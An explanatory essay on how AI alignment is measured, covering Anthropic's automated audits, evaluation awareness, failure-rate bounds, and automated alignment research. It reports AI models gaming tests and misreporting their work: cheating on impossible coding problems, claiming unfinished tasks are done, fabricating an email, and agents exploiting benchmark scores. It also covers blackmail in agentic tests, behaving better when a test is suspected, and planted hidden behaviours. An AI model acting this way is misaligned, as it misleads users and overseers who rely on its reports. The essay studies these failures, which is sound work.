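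Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, which are reports on each new model's abilities and risks. For the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic ran about 600 instructions three times each, for a total of about 1,800 investigations per model. The main score, for "misaligned behavior", covers both helping people do harm and doing harm unasked. A model can therefore improve its score by refusing more bad requests, even if it is no less likely to do harm unasked.

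Some transcripts are hard to judge. In one investigation of an early version of Opus 4.5, the auditor played a user who asked the model what it would most like to look up. The model searched for news about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The auditor supplied fake search results about Anthropic shutting down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model had been told the user would not see the results, and it wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field without mentioning the shutdown or the scandal.

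When the researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found signs that it had taken the reports for a planted attempt to manipulate it, and Anthropic trains its models to ignore such attempts. They also found activity that they associate with holding back one's true thoughts. Anthropic thought the training had probably caused the omission and was not especially worried about the case itself. A judge that reads only the transcript would see what looks like a lie to protect the company, and couldn't tell whether the model was instead ignoring a suspected trick.

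### Six months of better scores

Leike was nervous in early 2025. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and some of the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike wrote a memo to his colleagues about these problems, and he now says the memo did not age well.

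The audits are Leike's main reason for changing his mind. Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, scored much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both released on 22 May. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, scored better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that fixed tests and users' impressions also suggest improvement. The system card reports that Opus 4.5 improved on the misalignment score by more than 60 percent over Opus 4.1, which was released between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

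Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic expanded the audit to about 2,400 investigations per model and found Opus 4.6 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. For each system card, Anthropic revises the scenarios and scoring criteria and uses newer models as auditors and judges. It runs the same version of the audit on every model in a card, so scores can be compared within a card but not between cards.

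In "agentic misalignment", a model working as an agent deliberately harms people or its own organisation, for instance through blackmail. Leike's team made training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and reward model data to discourage it. He reports that the rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

According to the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on "honeypots", staged temptations to do something terrible, which resembled the tests for agentic misalignment. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate may therefore partly reflect training on similar prompts. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 without such prompts, using conversations in which users ask for advice and an unethical solution would be convenient. Its near-zero rate suggests that what it learned about giving advice carried over to its own actions.

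### Does the model know it is being tested?

Leike's claim also depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores are too good. The simplest check is to count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. Opus 4.5 mentioned this in fewer than 10 percent of the investigations.

A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the researchers looked for signs of awareness in its internal activity. They told the model in some prompts that it was being tested and in others that it wasn't, and used the difference in activity as a rough marker. Suppressing this marker while the model ran moderately increased bad behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. A somewhat different version of the experiment increased it only slightly in Opus 4.5, and only in a few settings. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 would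 have scored far better than Opus 4.1 even if it had been much less aware of being tested.

Leike writes that his team found and removed a dataset that had caused much of the evaluation awareness, and that Opus 4.5 ended up "a lot less eval aware". But the system card reports that the awareness the model expressed in words, though lower in an early version, rose during training and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Leike may be referring to the internal experiments, or to a version trained on the removed data, but someone who read only his post would think the problem was smaller than the system card's results suggest.

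How often a model mentions being tested may reveal little about how well it recognises tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that models may stop mentioning a test partly because it has become obvious to them. He agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested isn't distorting the results much yet.

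### Work that only looks finished

Greenblatt gives Claude large, difficult tasks and often lets a team of AI agents work on them for a long time without supervision. He finds that the models oversell what they have done, play down problems, stop early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheat without making that clear.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new machines and reported success, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed.

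Other AI agents didn't reliably expose such problems. Greenblatt had several agents try to improve the same score using different approaches, and one of them cheated blatantly. He asked another model to describe the approaches and merge them. It didn't clearly point out the cheating, and he wasted time improving the merged result. The model reported the cheating immediately when he asked about it.

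He tried many countermeasures. One let an agent stop only after it declared that it had completed an entire checklist, but the agent sometimes declared this falsely. Separate reviewers helped more, but the first agent's write-up often misled them. He estimates that tailoring prompts and reviews to the worst cases solved about 80 percent of one problem and 50 percent of a related one.

These failures could come from a lack of ability rather than misalignment, and Greenblatt says he can't be sure which it is for many of his examples. But if a model admits as soon as it is asked that it skipped half the task, it was able to say so in its report, whatever the reason for the skipped work.

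The evidence comes mostly from one person's experience, with few counts and no controlled comparison. He chooses tasks near the limit of what the models can do, often ones that no program can check, and he says that people who work closely with Claude on ordinary programming will see fewer problems. He noticed more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had also started giving it harder tasks. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task, though he doesn't know how far that figure applies to others. Several readers described similar behaviour, but people with such stories are more likely to comment on a post like this. One said that Opus 4.6 breaks something several times a week and then dismisses the failing test as an old fault.

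Anthropic's own tests support part of what he says. The Opus 4.6 system card reports how often models cheated on two sets of coding problems. The first set came from the models' training and consisted of problems on which earlier models had often cheated. The testers had made the second set impossible to solve, so a model could either say so or cheat to pass.

| Model | Problems from training | Impossible problems | Impossible problems, with an instruction not to cheat |
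|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 50% | 23% |

Opus 4.6 never cheated on the familiar problems, but it cheated on half of the impossible ones. When the instructions told it to report infeasible tasks, it still cheated on almost a quarter of them. The card also describes impossible tasks on a computer with a graphical interface, where Opus 4.6 sometimes made up an email and sent it when told to forward one that wasn't in the inbox.

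The card's evidence about false claims of completion is mixed, which the overall audit score does not show. Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much it had done more often than Opus 4.5 in a sample of conversations from late January 2026 that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged. It did so less often than Opus 4.5 when both models continued older conversations in which other Claude models had behaved badly.

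### Greenblatt's explanation and predictions

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks training is the main cause. If a human or automated grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second is often easier to produce. A model may also learn to stop early because some training setups penalise long answers or cut them off. He suspects the behaviour comes from a mix of learned habits and motivated reasoning, of which the model may hardly be aware. He doesn't think Claude has a hidden plan or is sabotaging anyone.

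This would explain why the problem is worst on work that is hard to check, where training rewards are least reliable. It would also make audits less informative, since the judge assesses the same kind of work and a good write-up can mislead it too.

He gives three reasons why the system cards led him to expect better models than he found. He uses the models in unusual ways, Anthropic has fitted them too closely to its own tests and its employees' experience, and some of the difference may come from commercial pressure or other biases. He offers no evidence to distinguish between these reasons. His unusual use could explain much of the difference even if the tests have no faults.

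In April 2026 he estimated about a 70 percent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that they would be virtually gone. These estimates are for tasks that would be as hard for April 2027 models as his tasks were for the models he was using. Without that condition, a more capable model would seem better aligned just because the old tasks had become easy. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

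He considers the problem dangerous even without a scheming AI because much alignment research is work of this kind. He fears that companies will hand safety research to AI agents that produce large amounts of sloppy but convincing work. He also thinks that much more capable models with a similar drive might eventually seize control of whatever determines whether they appear to succeed.

### "Pretty aligned" compared with what?

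An AI company employee commented on the post that he is one of the people who call current models "pretty aligned". Greenblatt's examples convinced him that the problems were more common than he had thought, and on reflection he decided he had also underrated their importance. But he thought Greenblatt had left out the good news.

In his view, current models had not done several things that people had feared from models this capable. They didn't work out how their training operated in order to exploit it, pursue harmful goals persistently, secretly undermine oversight, plan to cover up their mistakes, or manipulate events beyond their assigned task. He thought that people who treat each new failure as bad news should treat the absence of these worse ones as good news, but he still didn't consider the models aligned enough to automate alignment research. The failures Greenblatt described are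 easier to detect and less adversarial than the ones on this list.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that the models weren't persistently pursuing harmful goals or scheming (secretly working against their overseers). He was less sure about training, because some OpenAI models had reasoned quite hard about how a grader would score them. He was also unsure about cover-ups, because an early version of Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, tried to conceal mistakes.

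He also thought the good news should change his mind only a little, because he had never expected scheming at this stage. Looking back, he estimated that he would have put the chance at about 2 percent for models at the level of Mythos Preview. How much the absence of detected scheming should reassure someone depends on their starting estimate and on how well the tests work. If, to use an invented figure, the available tests would expose 80 percent of schemers, then finding none should lower an estimate of 2 percent to about 0.4 percent and an estimate of 50 percent to about 17 percent. If the tests would expose only 20 percent of schemers, the 50 percent estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

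The cheating had surprised Greenblatt because he had expected companies to train it away before releasing a model, which he thought would be easy. He concluded that the technical problem looks easier than he had thought at any given level of ability, but that companies are handling it worse than he had expected.

Another reader questioned how reassuring the list was. Developers have mostly trained models on short, separate tasks, which do little to instill long-term goals, so models may acquire such goals once training changes. The list is also out of date for some models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hid their cheating and tried to work out how a grader scored them.

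### What a test with no failures shows

Even if a very large audit found no failures, many could still occur in use, because people use a popular model far more often than any developer can test it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a calculation for simulator runs that also applies here. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After 1,000 such runs the bound is 0.3 percent, so a million uses could still include about 3,000 failures.

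The audit of Opus 4.6 had about 2,400 investigations per model. If all had been independent and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.125 percent, or 1,250 failures in a million uses. But Anthropic ran each of about 770 instructions three times, so the investigations were not all independent. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be about 0.4 percent, or 3,900 in a million.

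The published scores are also averages, so they combine how severe failures are with how often they happen. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons in a quarter of cases might get the same middling score for cooperating with misuse as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. An average near zero could also include a few terrible runs, so the company publishes charts that separate severity from frequency.

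The bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose that 1 percent of real tasks are as hard as Greenblatt's worst ones and that the model cheats on half of them. A million uses will then include 5,000 cases of cheating. If the audit contains no such tasks, it can find no cheating however many runs it has. The table of coding problems gives a small example of this. Someone who had tested Opus 4.6 only on the familiar problems would have recorded no cheating.

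Evaluation awareness changes the conditions too, even when the tasks are the same. Let $q$ be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those. If $r$ is its failure rate when it believes the situation is real, each test run fails with probability $(1-q)\,r$, so after $n$ clean runs

$$r \ \lesssim\ \frac{3}{n\,(1-q)}$$

In the AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 4.6 recognised a single interaction as a test 45.5 percent of the time when asked. With that value for $q$, 1,000 clean runs give a bound of about 0.55 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Moderate awareness weakens a clean result only moderately, which agrees with Anthropic's experiments on Opus 4.5. If the model recognised 90 percent of tests, the bound would be 3 percent, and at 99.7 percent the clean runs would rule out nothing. More runs can't fix this if $q$ approaches 1 as models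 become more capable.

### Four reasons for doubt

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky compares testing AI with testing cars. A manufacturer can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real crash, because the car behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Karnofsky gives four reasons why testing AI may not work this way.

He names the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. If a developer changes the training and then less often catches its models deceiving people, the models may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch them. The audit score would improve in all three cases. One way researchers try to tell these cases apart is to suppress a model's awareness of tests, which works only if they have found the right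 activity to suppress.

An AI might behave well only while people can correct it, and nobody can safely test what it would do once they can't. Audits simulate such situations with invented companies and tools. The simulations work only if they convince the AI being tested, so Anthropic now lets its auditor draw on real internal documents and code.

Karnofsky's third worry, that researchers were like doctors who can experiment only on mice, applies somewhat less today. In 2022 hardly any AI system could deceive its supervisors in the way he feared, and he suggested training some to do it so that researchers could study them. Anthropic has since trained models to sabotage the company and found that its audit could identify them. But the researchers had to read transcripts, because they could not tell some of the dangerous models from merely erratic ones by the scores alone.

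The last worry is that AI systems far more capable than people could be as hard to prepare for as first contact with extraterrestrials. Leike agrees this problem is unsolved. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, made much the same point to Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved*.

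Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that fits the dispute between Leike and Greenblatt. An eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want to please him for now, and some are schemers who want his money. Greenblatt and the company employee agree that current Claude models are probably not schemers. Greenblatt's evidence suggests that on hard work they are often closer to sycophants than to saints, and the child can't easily tell those two apart when he has to judge the work himself.

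### Later models and failed tests

Some of Greenblatt's complaints soon became less pressing. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of his post, and one reader who tried it found that it left tasks unfinished less often. Alignment also kept improving, according to the company's audit. Anthropic calls the later Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, with better scores than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

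A model with a better audit score can still be more dangerous, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's card, quotes Anthropic's assessment that the overall risk from misalignment was very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It also notes that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did in Anthropic's audit, but less often in results from Petri, the company's public auditing tool.

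*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the judges come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It stresses that none of this shows Opus 4.8 to be unsafe. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* earlier made a similar complaint about Claude evaluating Claude, and added that outside testers get only days to test.

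Using judges from several companies reduces the risk of a Claude model favouring its relatives, though it doesn't help with work that no current model can judge. When Anthropic ran Petri on models from different developers for the Opus 4.6 card, it averaged the scores given by a Claude, a Gemini and a GPT model, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were still at or near the top. Anthropic had also audited OpenAI's models alongside its own in 2025, and found that none of them were egregiously misaligned but all of them behaved worryingly in some simulated situations.

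Suppose a developer shelves a new model because, in internal tests, it doesn't reliably stay within the limits its instructions set. Evaluation awareness casts less doubt on this failure than it would on a pass, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test should have done better here. An unrealistic test can still provoke behaviour that real use never would, but the developer can examine the failures and decide whether that happened. If the developer then retrains the model until it passes the same tests, the pass will be weaker evidence than the failure was, unless the developer also uses tests that weren't part of the retraining.

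## Scoring alignment research by its measured results

Scores used to rank models can also be used to rank the research behind them. If a new training method lowers the rate of deception in an audit, its inventor can cite the drop as evidence that it works. Such scores became more important in 2026, when researchers began giving alignment problems to teams of AI agents. The agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days, far more than people can check one by one, so researchers rely on scores to decide which ones to examine.

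### What researchers can measure

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists the areas of alignment research where he thinks progress has become measurable. Automated audits measure how well aligned a production model is. Automated attacks on safeguards measure progress on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it. For three other areas, he names a single measure, performance gap recovered (PGR). One of these areas is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge.

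PGR comes from experiments on how people could train an AI that knows more than they do. A small "weak" model stands in for the people and a larger "strong" one for the AI. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the experimenters train the strong model on those labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on the correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

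For example, suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of test questions correctly, and the strong model answers 80 percent correctly after training on the correct labels. If the strong model gets 75 percent after training on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 would mean that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a PGR of 1 would mean that it did as well as it does when trained on the correct labels.

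A PGR of 1 in this example would still leave a fifth of the answers wrong. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 62 percent instead of 80, a measurement error of one point would change the PGR by 0.5. Nor can researchers tell from a high PGR how the strong model got its answers. It may have used a pattern in the test questions instead of learning from its teacher, which would be useless to people who want to supervise a superintelligence. The experimenters also need correct labels to calculate the ceiling, and nobody has those labels for the problem they ultimately care about.

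### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR on the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents shared their findings and code, and after five more days they reached 0.97. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

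The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on other tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much weaker at code.

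A method from the experiment also failed to help a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain with Anthropic's own training system was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out enough of what Sonnet 4 knew, though they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

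The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and skipped the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, they could also learn the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified such entries, but some of the shortcuts also worked on the unfamiliar questions they had set aside to test generalisation. Those questions contained the same patterns, and setting aside test data helps only if the data doesn't share the flaw that the method exploits.

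Agents can also work on scores other than PGR. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that directly reduces a model's rate of safety failures, such as sycophancy and political bias.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much broader experiment at Anthropic. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public benchmarks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train the behaviour out of a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could not use benchmark data or train the model to imitate a more capable one.

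The score resembles PGR. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that starts at 50 percent and closes 82 percent of the gap ends at 91 percent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. An agent therefore can't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 percent but the geometric mean is 43 percent. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

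For each failure, the researchers hid one more test from the agents. The table gives the best score on the visible benchmarks and describes the hidden test.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy against the user's real aim | 96% | choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | stating under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% | new situations that reward lying |
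| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | an agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | an unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Social bias | letting a person's group influence what it writes | 60% | scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | revealing or using personal data improperly | 57% | cases under a different regulation |
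| Power seeking | harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | 41% | new games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | claims that the supplied source doesn't support | 40% | checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's false belief | 26% | false premises over several turns |

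The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The researchers then used those tests to choose a method for each failure. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison using the auditing tool Petri, and they still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to exploit the visible benchmarks. When the researchers let agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

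However, the hidden tests cover a limited range because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests of the same underlying mechanism. A method that stops a model from lying under pressure may not stop it from lying when told to. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The paper's claim that the methods preserve general ability is weaker than it sounds. A method failed the check on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following only if its score fell by a statistically significant amount, usually more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the method against prompt injection. A model that has become worse at following instructions in general may also follow fewer injected ones, so part of that method's measured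 improvement could have come from lost ability.

Sycophancy and deception are also problems in much larger models, so the team tried a harder case. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had worked specifically to raise this score, and the comparison does not cover failures outside the audit.

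### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods. Each person had already written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop a method. The team then implemented the methods and scored them on the same benchmarks.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 10 percent. On sycophancy, they closed 26 and 12 percent, respectively. On three failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

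Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas, or more time to develop them.

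Anthropic's announcement says the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent. The 20 percent figure probably refers to the average human idea, since the paper's chart compares that average with the agents' best. The best human idea that passed the ability check closed more than half of the gap. It used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

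The experiment is better evidence for the division of labour that Chen and colleagues propose, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers received $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. But giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot in the earlier PGR experiment, so it is too early to conclude that agents never need guidance.

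A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. These counts include only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

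### Should the field have a number to raise?

Well before these experiments, Sam Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that one part of alignment research needed a shared score. He observed that someone who designs reinforcement learning algorithms can readily say that she is trying to get a higher average reward in standard environments. An alignment researcher has more trouble explaining her goal. She may say that fixing reward hacking without also fixing sycophancy would be good, but that she can't tell whether it would be real progress.

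Marks thinks this confusion is harmful. New researchers don't know what to work on, and people argue about which approaches are working because they can't measure progress. A few prominent people end up deciding what counts as important, and they may be wrong.

His proposed score depends on models in which researchers have planted a flaw. An AI agent tries to find the flaw in each model, both with and without a particular tool, such as a way to read the model's internal activity. The tool counts as progress if the agent finds the flaw more often with it. Marks admitted that the field didn't yet have enough good test models. He also wanted tests on flaws that had arisen naturally, such as the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, because a tool might work only on planted ones.

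The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in the comments. He called "numbers-go-up science" a contradiction in terms, because great science produces new concepts that nobody can score against the old ones. Predicting which open questions in biology Darwin's theory would answer, he argued, was about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo said that researchers who know beforehand which number they want to improve are doing engineering. He has nothing against engineering, but thinks it won't get far without scientific foundations. He also thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and thinks it's appropriate for them to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field.

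Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Physicists in 1945 convinced everyone that they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was recommending one particular metric after long thought, not metrics in general. This narrows the dispute to whether auditing scores are a good metric, which Ngo's examples from the history of science can't settle. Ngo's point about junior researchers still matters, because a shared score would influence what many of them choose to do.

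Other commenters addressed the metric itself. Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would be too unlike the misaligned AI he worries about. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so questioning them works well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the most dangerous systems. Fabien Roger thought building good test models was the hard and important part. He expected a given technique to find a particular flaw either almost always or almost never, so small improvements in an average score would matter little. Marks estimated that his team's first test model had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3.

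*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al.) released 56 test models in March 2026. The team planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, in four different ways each, and trained the models not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in about 37 percent of investigations. With the best tools, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts, it succeeded in more than half.

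The experiment supports Marks in one important respect. Some tools reliably produced the right evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent find the answer. The agent used them too rarely, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion. A researcher who tested only her own tool could easily have missed these failures.

It also gives some support to Greenblatt's concern. How easily the agent found a behaviour depended strongly on how the team had planted it. The best tools were especially effective on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, and it is unclear which planting method, if any, resembles how a dangerous model would become misaligned. The scoring was also generous, because an agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, while someone auditing a real model would have to work out which guess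 to believe.

### Errors that every reviewer shares

Leike suggests having AI models repeat their most interesting results many times to gain confidence in them. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or several closely related models, does most alignment research, the reviewers may share the researchers' mistakes.

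A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $c$ be the share of errors that every reviewer overlooks, and let $m$ be the chance that a reviewer misses any other error. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, the chance that all $n$ of them miss an error is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = c + (1-c)\,m^n$$

If each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss only 0.1 percent. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that $c$ is 0.05, the three miss about 5 percent, and adding a hundred more reviewers barely lowers that figure.

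The reader added that this risk can't be confined to a few difficult judgements. An agent that writes a program for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't practically check every such choice. People can still correct much of this today, because models have learned from human examples what a clear plot or a sound explanation looks like. The reader expected those examples to become less useful as models surpass human abilities.

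Bowkis and colleagues give another reason why AI agents' research errors may be harder to find than human ones. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If each round of training removes exactly what the reviewers catch, about 9 errors remain after two rounds, and 8 of them are subtle. The reviewers would catch fewer than 2 of these 9 and might conclude that the agent had become very reliable. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some AI errors to look unlike human mistakes, and some arguments to be too difficult for people to evaluate. All of these problems can arise without sabotage by the agents.

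The experiment on ten failures partly avoids the problem because it has benchmarks, some of which score answers by fixed rules. But Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, and another Claude model conducted and judged the Petri audits. A blind spot common to Claude models could have affected several of these steps. Models from other companies may share some blind spots with Claude because they learn from much the same text.

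### Problems without a trustworthy score

Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise, while Leike lists it among those that researchers can measure with PGR. Both are right, because researchers can measure an oversight method on questions whose answers they already know, but not in the same way on the questions people need it for, which only the AI can answer.

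Many other parts of alignment also lack a trustworthy score. Nobody can directly check whether a model reports everything it knows. No benchmark covers rare failures or failures that nobody has thought of. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so it takes too long to collect the hundreds of attempts an agent would need to learn from. And when researchers combine many findings to judge whether a system is safe to release, they have no answer key to check their judgement against.

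Leike calls some of this work "hard fuzzy tasks" and says his team made little progress on it, although it was a focus of their oversight research for much of 2025. He compares aligning a superintelligence with today's methods to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He proposes writing down criteria for good work, letting agents optimise for them, and revising them whenever the agents find a way to cheat. This can work as long as people recognise the cheating. He also expects AI could make up for poor judgement of which ideas are promising by trying very many of them, but someone still has to recognise the good results.

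Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents to evaluate work that has no answer key. That would make PGR far more valuable than its use in one experiment suggests. Uneven transfer from chat to code and the lack of a clear gain on Sonnet 4 are reasons to doubt that such a solution is close. Bowkis and colleagues also regard generalisation from easier tasks and scalable oversight as the leading candidates for evaluating such work, but they argue that both face new difficulties when applied to alignment research.

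Chen and colleagues suggest two ways of trying to create scores where none exist. One is to train a model on the record of earlier AI generations' failures to predict which failures the next generation will have. The other is to build tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. The predictions would be least reliable for a failure unlike any in the record.

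Ngo would rely on researchers' own judgement and on theories that make surprising predictions. A theory of how training produces hidden goals could meet his standard by predicting, before anyone had tried it, which kind of training would produce a model that conceals a goal. Researchers could then train a model that way and check whether it does. Marks would probably welcome the same experiment, since he thinks it is fine to construct a test after having the insight. They would still disagree about how many people should work on problems for which someone else has already defined a score.
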